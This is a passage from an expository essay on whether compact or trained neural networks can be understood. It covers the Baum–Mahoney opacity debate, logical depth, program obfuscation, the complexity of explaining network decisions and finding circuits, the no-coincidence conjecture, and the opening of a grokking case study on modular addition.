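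An estimate of the floor that doesn't depend on any one method of rounding would help settle whether (c) holds there. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proposes the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearby weight settings shrinks as we require a loss closer to the trained network's. If one in 2^k of the nearby settings is good enough, about k bits are enough to specify a good one. The paper finds that the coefficient correlates with how far compression can go in practice. But it only measures the neighbourhood of the trained weights, and a much shorter program might be far from them, just as no series of small improvements leads from the list of squares to the loop.

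## Whether an incompressible program is therefore unexplainable

According to premise 5, if nobody can feasibly shorten a program further, whether it came from evolution or training, then nobody can understand it by inspecting it. Baum and Matt Mahoney, of the Hutter Prize, both argued for a version of this opacity claim, but from different starting points.

### Too hard or too big

Baum makes his version of the claim in a single hedged sentence in his 2009 abstract, about the codings that evolution found. Just before it, he writes that the mind seems to contain many ingeniously crafted modules, and that figuring out each one would take at least the work of a doctoral dissertation. Even ten thousand modules would be manageable at one dissertation each, since American universities award more than 50,000 research doctorates a year. But Baum adds that some modules may be much harder, and that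 evolution spent massive computational resources on designing them. His case for opacity therefore seems to rest on the idea that a program that was very hard to find may also be very hard to figure out.

In November 2006, Mahoney estimated on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that a machine needs about 10^9 bits of knowledge to converse like a person. That is roughly the compressed size of a gigabyte of text, or a thousand books. (The Hutter Prize record for a gigabyte of Wikipedia is 886 million bits, so the conversion is about right.) If a machine stores less than a brain does, he wrote, it won't be as intelligent as a person, and if it stores more, no person can know everything it does. Changing the representation doesn't help, because there are still 10^9 bits.

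He illustrated this with diagrams of concepts joined by links, which AI researchers often draw with a few links per concept. With 100,000 concepts, enough for a large vocabulary, 10^9 bits works out to about 10,000 links per concept, too many for anyone to build or debug the diagram by hand.

Mahoney also compared the brain to a computer that can't simulate another computer with greater Kolmogorov complexity. This claim about computers is wrong as stated, because a small universal computer can run a program of any length supplied as input. The comparison supports only the weaker point that nobody can hold the whole program in their head.

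Baum's 80 million bits would fill only about 80 of Mahoney's thousand books, which one person could read in under two years. So if Baum's program is opaque, size isn't the reason, and his worry would remain even if the program were small. Mahoney was worried about size, because nobody could remember a thousand volumes of plain facts, even if every page were easy to understand. *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears, which is not what Kolmogorov complexity measures.

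### Looking things up, setting bounds and asking

James Ratcliff, another member of the list, replied that Wikipedia is huge too, and anyone can look inside and find that poison ivy causes rashes. Mahoney agreed that people could search, sample, edit and test a large knowledge base, but said they couldn't read or know all of it. He used "opaque" to mean that examining the machine's internal representation gives no advantage over examining the data it learned from.

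The fact that a program can't be compressed doesn't mean it can't be explained. In a telephone directory with 100,000 names in random order, finding one name means reading 50,000 entries on average. If the names are in alphabetical order, 17 are enough, because each look halves the part that remains. The entries are the same, so rearranging information can make it much easier to use without making it shorter.

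Mahoney gave an example of a representation more like the shuffled directory. Researchers had made a table of word associations from 50 million words of news, compressed it into a few thin matrices, and used it to answer analogy questions from a college entrance test. Mahoney said nobody could point to the number that links "cat" with "dog". But the information is spread across the two words' rows, and one can calculate the strength of the link by combining them.

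Mark Waser challenged Mahoney to name one thing that people couldn't understand and debug given enough time. Mahoney named Google, arguing that nobody could predict its results even with full access to its servers. Waser answered that anyone with the database and the ranking algorithm could get the exact result by running the algorithm on the database. Mahoney replied that you couldn't predict what your copy of Google would output either.

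Waser's better argument was that people can bound what a system does without predicting it. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but we can be sure that the air won't all gather in one half. With about 10^27 molecules, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance is one in 2^(10^27). This guarantee requires no knowledge of individual molecules, but it depends on their moving almost independently, unlike the parts of a program. A bound on a program's behaviour therefore needs its own argument, which may be hard to find.

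Ratcliff also wanted to ask the machine for its reasons. If it had to decide whether some leaves were safe to pick, it should produce a plan that a person could read and correct. Mahoney expected such machines to give reasons, but thought the reasons would come from their model of language and would not describe their internal workings. When a driver explains that he turned left to get petrol, his answer is useful because it leaves out the gap in the traffic and the nerve signals to his arms. But a machine's answer may be false, and checking it against the internal workings requires the inspection that asking was supposed to replace.

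### Four meanings of "understand"

When Waser said that one could understand Google, he meant that one could follow the calculation. Mahoney meant foreseeing the result. There are at least four things that someone who claims to understand a program might be able to do:

- describe it in fewer bits
- answer a particular question about its behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a file
- trace a computation through parts that have names, such as "this routine sorts the list"
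- predict its output without running it

Premise 5 is true by definition if understanding means describing a program in fewer bits. Whether it holds for the other abilities depends on the program.

| Case | Shorter description | Answering questions | Tracing named parts | Predicting without running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone directory | Barely possible | Easy if the order suits the question | Easy | Not possible for a missing entry |
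| Alpha-beta chess search | Barely possible | Often possible | Easy | Rarely possible |
| Minified code | Barely possible | Possible with effort | Parts remain, names don't | About as hard as before |
| Obfuscated program | Exists, but nobody can find it | Often infeasible | Infeasible | Often infeasible |

Telephone numbers are nearly arbitrary. A seven-digit number takes about 23 bits, so the numbers of 100,000 people take about 2.3 million bits however they are encoded. Yet a child can look up a person's number in a directory. Finding out whose number you have is less convenient, because it requires reading through the directory or having a second one sorted by number.

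The directory is a counterexample to the opacity claim as a general rule, but Baum could fairly object that he means programs that generalise, and the directory doesn't, since you can't work out a missing entry from the others. Alpha-beta search is a better test because Baum uses it to illustrate Occam's razor. He points out that a few lines of code can accurately value a huge number of chess positions.

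An alpha-beta program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula (such as counting pieces), and assumes that each player will choose the best move. It saves time by ignoring moves that can't affect its choice. Suppose it has found that one move guarantees a score of at least 3, and is now considering another. If the opponent has a reply that limits this second move to a score of 1, the program can skip the other replies, because the second move is already worse. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are 1.8 billion final positions to examine when looking six moves ahead. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can ignore all but about 86,000 of them and still choose an equally good move.

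This program shows that a short program can generalise without being opaque. Programmers understand it very well. They can prove that skipping moves never changes the value it calculates, and they can explain a particular choice by showing the line of play it calculated would follow. In a difficult position, though, they still can't predict its move without running it.

However, people designed alpha-beta search, and they had the reasoning before they had the code. Evolution leaves no such reasoning behind. Minified code gives some idea of how much this matters. Web developers routinely strip programs of comments, spaces and meaningful names so that pages load faster. For example,

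`function area(width, height) { return width * height }`

becomes

`function a(b,c){return b*c}`

The new version does exactly the same thing in 27 characters instead of 54, but it is harder to read. A reader can still see that it multiplies two numbers, but has to find out from the rest of the program that they are a width and a height. For a large program this can take weeks, though it is possible because the parts are still there.

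### Programs disguised on purpose

Cryptographers can hide the parts as well. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can disguise every program so well that you learn nothing from its code that you couldn't learn by running it. They proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, no fast method can determine which of them a disguised program came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that many cryptographers find plausible, although their method is far too slow for practical use.

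The definition is enough to make some very simple programs unreadable. Suppose program A outputs "no" for every input. Program B runs your input through a pseudorandom generator that stretches 256 bits into 512, and outputs "yes" only if the result matches a stored 512-bit string. We pad A with useless instructions until it is as long as B.

If the stored string comes from coin flips, the chance that any password produces it is at most one in 2^256. So B almost certainly outputs "no" for every password, just like A, and nobody can tell the disguised versions apart. If the stored string is instead one that the generator produces from a secret password, B outputs "yes" for that password. But no fast method can distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, so the disguised version of this B still looks the same as the disguised A.

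Someone who has the disguised A therefore cannot feasibly establish that it always outputs "no", although a one-line program does the same thing. No fast tool that preserves a program's behaviour can reliably shorten it to that line either. Such a tool couldn't shorten the version with the password to the same line, so anyone could tell the two apart by its results.

This is the strongest example for the opacity claim, because the program is infeasible to shorten or to understand. But both difficulties come from the disguise, which someone worked hard to apply, and not from the shortness of the hidden program.

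### Do compact programs have readable parts?

Baum's own theory gives a reason to expect readable parts, because he argues that a compact enough program has to consist of modules that capture real concepts. In Palermo's reading, once such a program interacts with the world, its elements come to represent elements of the world. A reader could then name the modules and trace a computation through them.

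Baum thinks people can't see inside their mental modules, but at the "meaning-level" they can say why they call a module and give examples of its inputs and outputs. He planned software in which a person would supply such examples and an automatic search would find matching code. People would then write programs using concepts they might not be able to code themselves. If this worked, each module would stay opaque, but people would understand the program as an arrangement of modules. The program would then be much less opaque than premise 5 claims.

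Compact programs reuse their parts heavily, which makes them harder to read. If 50 tasks share one routine, someone who wants to know what the routine is for may have to look at all 50, and changing it to improve one task may break the others. Programmers sometimes copy a routine for this reason, accepting a longer program whose parts they can read and change separately.

Very tight compression can remove the boundaries between parts. In the arithmetic coding example, the word "sat" took only 0.32 bits, so in a long message a single bit can carry information about several words. Nobody can read such a message directly, but the receiver can decode it into a longer, readable one.

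The readability of a compact program may therefore depend on how far it is compressed. Reusing a routine saves a great deal of space and leaves something that a reader can find and name. Removing every boundary might save a few per cent more, but generalisation doesn't require it. If clear boundaries made a program 5% longer, the number of examples required by the Occam bound would rise by only about 5%. So premise 1 doesn't imply that an evolved program must be unreadable, though it doesn't guarantee readable boundaries either, because evolution doesn't select boundaries for their readability.

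### Explanations longer than the program

An explanation can be longer than the thing it explains, contrary to the assumption in premise 5. Programmers explain a ten-line program with two pages of commentary, and the proof that alpha-beta search never misses a better move is longer than the code. The original source code of the minified program is twice as long as the minified version and explains it quite well.

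Logic provides an extreme example, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys used in 1993. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single one is enough, "not both", which they write as a stroke. Four years later Jean Nicod reduced all the axioms of propositional logic to one formula containing only strokes. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, point out, this makes the list of basic principles very short and ordinary reasoning very awkward. "A or B" becomes

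(A | A) | (B | B),

and the version they give of "A if and only if B", built from two "if" statements joined by "and", has 12 letters and 11 strokes. To make the system usable, one has to define the ordinary connectives and prove the ordinary laws. The system that people can follow is the longer one.

It may seem odd that this helps, because the added laws all follow from the axiom and in a sense contain no new information. The physicist Charles Bennett explained what they do contain in the 1980s, with a measure called logical depth. In one version,

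depth_s(x) = the smallest number of steps in which some program of at most K(x) + s bits prints x.

Here s is a small allowance, say 100 bits, so that the measure doesn't depend on finding the very shortest program. A million coin flips are shallow, because a program that contains them is about as short as any, and it prints them at once. A million zeros are shallow too. A table of the planets' positions for every day of the next century has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate it from the laws of motion and today's positions. But it is deeper than the coin flips, because the calculation takes many steps. Someone with the table has no more information than someone with the laws and today's positions, but doesn't have to do the calculation.

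An explanation can be valuable even if it adds almost no information to a program, because it can save a long computation. Suppose there is a proof that a certain program never deletes a file, and that a person can check the proof in an afternoon. Given the program, we can specify such a proof in a few words, as the first one we would reach by going through all possible proofs in order of length. The proof therefore adds almost nothing to the program's Kolmogorov complexity, but finding it through this search could take longer than the age of the universe.

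A program that nobody can shorten may still have a good explanation, but that explanation could be hard to find. If the explanation is deep even for someone who has the program, no short method will find it quickly, and the reader will need information from elsewhere, such as what the program is for or how it developed.

Some short programs do resist explanation in this way. One takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Anyone can follow each step, and computers have checked every starting number up to at least 10^20, but nobody knows whether the program always reaches 1. The obstacle has little to do with compression, because making the program longer or shorter wouldn't answer the question.

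### Explanations that leave things out

An explanation may also be lossy, meaning that it omits details or is sometimes wrong. It can then be compressed much further. A million coin flips take a million bits to record exactly, but only about 531,000 if up to a tenth of the recorded flips may be wrong. The saving can be far greater for something with structure, because a few rules may cover most cases and the explanation can omit a long list of exceptions. For example, the rule "It marks emails as spam if they promise a prize and ask for money" could match a spam filter's decisions nine times out of ten, in far fewer bits than the filter itself.

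Whether a lossy explanation is good enough depends on the question it has to answer. The statement "this program always outputs no" is correct for almost every input to the disguised program with a secret password, but someone who uses that program to guard a door needs to know about the exception. A lossy explanation can therefore have a low average error and still be useless for ruling out rare behaviour.

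Philosophers who define understanding by compression mostly have lossy explanations in mind, which leave out some detail. Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the situation.

He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers only the strategy and the rules, and can rebuild the rest.

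This definition requires only that the description a person carries in her head be short and yield the useful information, so it gives premise 5 less support than it first seems to. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding must always simplify a complicated world, because otherwise it wouldn't fit in a mind. People understand heat as the motion of molecules without being able to recite the theorems of statistical mechanics. In the same way, someone could understand an incompressible program if the facts that matter about it follow from a few principles. Wilkenfeld would not say that someone understands the program if she merely knows which button starts it, since the computer then produces the useful information.

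### Kepler and the stenographer

Wilkenfeld concedes that some compression doesn't aid understanding, such as a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof, but replies that people rarely compress that way. Queloz and Beckmann think the difference between compression that aids understanding and compression that doesn't needs a better explanation. In their example, Johannes Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have made the records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets.

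They conclude that compression is a "representational shadow" of understanding, not the same thing. Understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which makes the subject more predictable and so easier to compress. Kepler's model captured the motion of the planets, while the stenographer had captured only regularities in Brahe's notation. So one has to ask both whether someone has compressed the data and which structure made the compression possible.

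Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, treats what a person understands as a network of connections that can itself be compressed. A more hostile essay, *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, argues that theories of intelligence as compression confuse shortening an object that already exists with writing a short program that generates one. It claims that intelligence doesn't need the first, and that the second applies just as well to a crystal.

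That last claim is too dismissive, because the Occam bound shows that short programs that fit a lot of data also predict, which matters. But the distinction exposes a weak step in the argument for premise 5. A mind may need a short program to generate its behaviour, but it doesn't follow that understanding the mind requires a still shorter version of that program. A reader can understand Kepler's three laws, for example, without being able to reduce them to two.

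Queloz and Beckmann also have their own account of why some systems are opaque. They suppose that people form models by minimising

L(future data given the model) + λ × L(model),

where L is again a length in bits and λ sets how much simplicity matters. Suppose a model of 1,000 bits leaves 9,000 bits of data unexplained, and another of 6,000 bits leaves only 3,000. If λ is 1, the longer model wins with a total of 9,000 against 10,000. If λ is 2, the shorter one wins with 11,000 against 15,000.

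Human memory is limited, which favours short models. Queloz and Beckmann argue that social life adds to this pressure. Experts have to show others that they can be trusted, and teachers have to pass on what they know. Both are easier with a few clear principles. A system that only has to predict has no such reason to keep its model simple. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this category.

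Baum suspects that evolved programs are hard to understand because they are so compact, while Queloz and Beckmann blame a lack of pressure towards simplicity. A stronger preference for short models should make a system easier to understand if Queloz and Beckmann are right, at least until its parts become too entangled to read, but could make it harder to understand if Baum is right. Engineers can store many trained networks in a quarter of the space with only moderate losses, so too much compactness is the less likely reason that today's networks are hard to understand.

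## What has been proved about the cost of inspecting a network

Inspecting networks might take too much computation even if compactness isn't what makes them hard to understand. Henry Gordon Rice proved the best-known limit on inspecting programs in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. This applies to whether a program outputs the square of its input, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which depends on the program's text.

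Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A tool that could recognise every squaring program would make this possible. For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then outputs the square of its own input. The new program squares numbers exactly when A stops, so the tool could be used to determine whether A stops.

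Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter for a trained network. A network that classifies images always stops after a fixed number of multiplications, and it has finitely many possible inputs because a computer stores each pixel in a few bits. The same is true of a language model if there is a limit on how much text it reads and writes. So we can in principle answer any question about such a network's behaviour by running it on every input. But there are about 10^1888 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so in practice we need a shortcut.

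### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to explain one decision of a model that reads a list of yes/no inputs and answers yes or no. They asked:

- How few inputs would have to change to flip the answer?
- Does a given set of inputs fix the answer, whatever the other inputs are? (If so, they call the set a sufficient reason.)
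- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If we know only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

Suppose a small network decides on loans. Its inputs are a (the applicant is over 25), b (has a job) and c (has a guarantor), each 1 if true and 0 if false. It has two hidden units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1) and h₂ = max(0, c − a).

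The network approves the loan if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.

| a (over 25) | b (job) | c (guarantor) | h₁ | h₂ | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

An applicant who is over 25 and has a job and a guarantor gets a yes. Changing one input, the job, is enough to turn the answer to no. No single input is a sufficient reason for the yes, because for each one there is a row where it is 1 and the answer is no. Being over 25 and having a job is a sufficient reason, and so is having a job and a guarantor. The decision therefore has two equally short explanations, and only one includes age.

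With 100 inputs, this table would have about 10^30 rows. Barceló and his colleagues determined whether a fast alternative exists for three kinds of model: decision trees, which test one input at a time; linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold; and networks with hidden units.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the answer | fast | fast | as hard as finding an exam timetable (NP-complete) |
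| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | as hard as certifying that no timetable exists (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | as hard as finding a timetable | fast | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Number of completions with a yes | fast | as hard as counting timetables (#P-complete) | as hard as counting timetables |

The smallest change that flips a linear model's output is easy to find because each input contributes separately to the sum. One changes the input that contributes most to the current output, then the next, until the output flips. Multilayer networks have no such shortcut in general, because their units can compute AND, OR and NOT. For example, someone could build a network that outputs yes only if its input is a valid exam timetable. A fast method for finding the smallest change that flips the network's output on an invalid timetable would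 also find a valid one.

Finding the smallest change seems to be harder for deeper networks. Under an assumption about a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues prove that it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that add up a separate score for each input, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that combine several others.

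The results fit the common view that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, the textbook example of a readable model. Anyone can find *a* sufficient reason by following the branches that led to the answer. So a model can be easy to read even though some questions about it are intractable. Barceló and his colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

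### Inputs that never matter

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether an input can be dropped without changing any of a program's decisions is coNP-complete when the program is given as a Boolean circuit.

The preprint includes a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On the 510 distinct test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Most of those combinations presumably look nothing like a digit, so 11 may be the better answer for someone who will only ever give the classifier digits, though it is wrong for someone worried about strange inputs.

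Simas didn't have to run the classifier 4.3 billion times, because the classifier is built from a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives the same prediction for a whole box of input combinations, so Simas only had to compare boxes. This structure was available from the start, and finding it in an arbitrary program would have taken extra work.

### Finding circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour. They call this set of neurons or larger components a circuit, though it is not a Boolean circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) states several versions of this search as exact problems.

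A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network with all the other neurons switched off. A local circuit has to do this only for given inputs, and a global one for every possible input. The whole network is itself a sufficient circuit, so the difficulty is finding a small one.

Looking for a small global circuit is further compression, because the circuit is a smaller program with the same behaviour as the network. Deciding whether a global circuit of a given size exists, like minimising a Boolean formula, is as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For local circuits, the same decision is NP-complete.

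Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the task feasible, and neither does allowing rare failures. On standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and some percentage margins are also too tight for any fast method to guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for finding a few neurons whose removal changes the output, and for patching. In patching, researchers copy some neurons' activations from a run on one input into runs on others, and look for a small set of neurons that makes the network give the first input's answer. These problems remain hard even for networks with few layers.

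Other tasks are feasible. One can find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one list and weakly to every picture in another by running the network on both lists. With 20 candidate neurons, one can check whether removing any combination of them changes the output for a given input, since there are only about a million combinations. Checking this for every input is also feasible if the network has few possible inputs.

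Using a weaker definition of "minimal" can also make the search for a circuit feasible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the different definitions with a network of six components that read two bits, x₁ and x₂. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 both output x₁, components 4 and 5 both output the parity of the two bits, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs the parity of all six outputs, which equals x₂ because components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do components 4 and 5.

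- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, because it needs component 1.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. Components 1, 2 and 3 form such a circuit, although one could remove 2 and 3 together.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, as with components 2 and 4.
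- The smallest circuit of all is component 1 alone.

The circuit made of component 1 alone suggests that the network copies x₂, while the circuit made of components 2 and 4 suggests that it recovers x₂ from a mixture of both bits. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, so different explanations can be both faithful and subset-minimal.

Adolfi and colleagues show that local quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. If we switch off the neurons one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and, we can assume, wrong when everything is off, so at some point switching off a single neuron makes it wrong. We can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the interval. The resulting circuit may still contain many useless neurons.

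This may explain some disappointing results in practice. A method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so hardly changes the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a method this fast is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits it finds contain superfluous parts. They also point out that a circuit can match a network on the test inputs but not on others.

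Hadad and colleagues measured how often this happens in small image networks. They removed components one by one, using two tests. One accepted a removal if the circuit's output scores stayed close to the network's on sampled images. The other required a verification program to prove that the scores stayed close for *every* image in a small neighbourhood of the samples.

| Data set | Components, sampling | Time, sampling | Circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Components, proof | Time, proof |
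|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits found with proofs held throughout, and they were only slightly larger. Finding them took 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models.

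Hadad and his colleagues also proved that a stricter test can make the search easier. If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a single pass through the network that removes each component not needed for faithfulness always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary tests don't guarantee that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added, but under certain conditions, a test does if it covers whole ranges of inputs and of values for the components outside the circuit.

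### The no-coincidence conjecture

A conjecture from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, runs counter to the opacity claim. Eric Neyman stated it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It grew out of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

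The conjecture is about reversible Boolean circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is about e^(−1024), or one in 10^445. A circuit that flips every bit also has no such cases, for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

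The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads a circuit C and a text π, such that

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that V accepts
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π that V accepts.

Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but a checker could test for that by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Random testing doesn't work for P when n is large, because in a typical circuit without P, only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs violates it.

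If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. It would mean that whenever no valid exam timetable exists, there is a short proof of that. Requiring only 99% allows explanations that aren't proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Whether an input that ends in n zeros violates P then depends only on its middle n bits. These have 2^n possible settings, each with a chance of about one in 2^n of causing a violation, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having P. V must accept the circuits of this type that have P. It might do so based on this structure alone, and could then also accept some that don't have P.

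Some coincidences need no reason. Hilton, discussing the conjecture, gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of being true. There are about a thousand such possibilities, so about ten of them should be true by luck. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is far less likely than the length of its description would suggest.

A trained network predicts its training data well, which would also be extremely unlikely by chance. If the conjecture extends to networks, a short, checkable explanation of this success always exists, however compact the network is. That would conflict with the opacity claim, which implies that there may be no explanation anyone could check.

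Even then, people might not understand the explanation. The centre wants explanations that software can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures, and doesn't require them to make sense to people.

An explanation can exist and still be hard to find, just as a valid exam timetable can. People can use cryptography to build networks whose structure no efficient inspection will reveal. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also notes this worst-case limit. The conjecture is compatible with it, since whoever hid the structure could supply the explanation.

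There is little evidence for or against the conjecture so far. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for P was obvious, but small circuits have little room for anything obscure. He also suspects that even if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics, because one can't rule out that some circuit has P by luck.

Dunbar and Aaronson take a step towards a version for neural networks. They need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a striking pattern might not be a coincidence. With hidden units like those in the loan example, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, using an approximation for wide networks, that the outputs become nearly independent if the units are nonlinear and their average output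 is zero for normally distributed inputs. The property they propose is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

According to the paper, if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models. That inference seems too quick, because the paper's networks have random weights, and for most types of unit the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. Training selects networks very differently from choosing weights at random.

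In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reoriented its research around a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It now aims to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

The hardness theorems about networks are worst-case results. Their proofs construct the hard networks from puzzles such as exam timetables, without any training. Proving that ordinary trained networks are typically hard to inspect would require a mathematical description of what training typically produces, and nobody has one for large language models.

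The theorems also don't show that compactness makes a network hard to inspect, even where they prove that inspection is infeasible. Adding a million useless neurons to a network makes it much easier to compress, but it doesn't make the timetable puzzle inside it any easier to solve.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or contain superfluous parts, and their performance varies a lot between tasks. These failures could mean that finding circuits in trained networks is a hard problem, but they could also mean that researchers are still using poor methods.

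Hadad and colleagues got more encouraging results from experiments. They looked for small groups of components such that every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs, the simple one-pass search found a circuit of exactly this size, which is therefore the smallest possible. These were trained networks, and the theorems do not rule out the same search failing badly on others.

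An inspection that is feasible in theory can still take a lot of computation. If a proof took one minute per neuron, checking a million neurons once would take almost two years on one machine. But there is some reason to expect trained networks to be easier to inspect than the worst case. Gradient descent mostly learns regularities that improve prediction a little at a time, so it seems unlikely to produce a structure as well hidden as a cryptographic key unless someone deliberately hides one.

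## What researchers find when they open trained networks

Researchers take trained networks apart to test the claim that such networks are opaque. The results differ in how much they explain. Some explain a mechanism, meaning the steps by which a network does a whole task. Others explain only a behaviour, such as how a network reaches its answer to one prompt, or a fragment, such as what one internal quantity stands for.

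### Adding on a clock

The best-known success concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after eleven is four. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

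At first the network only memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and his colleagues then worked out from the weights what it had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle of a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which together mark a point on a circle.
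2. It adds the two angles with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the results of step 2 with another identity of the same kind. The score is 1 if c is right and lower if c is wrong.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and outputs the c with the highest total.

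A single frequency would work badly because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, since eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in those scores, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably. So the part the formula leaves out was noise that slightly hurt the network's performance.

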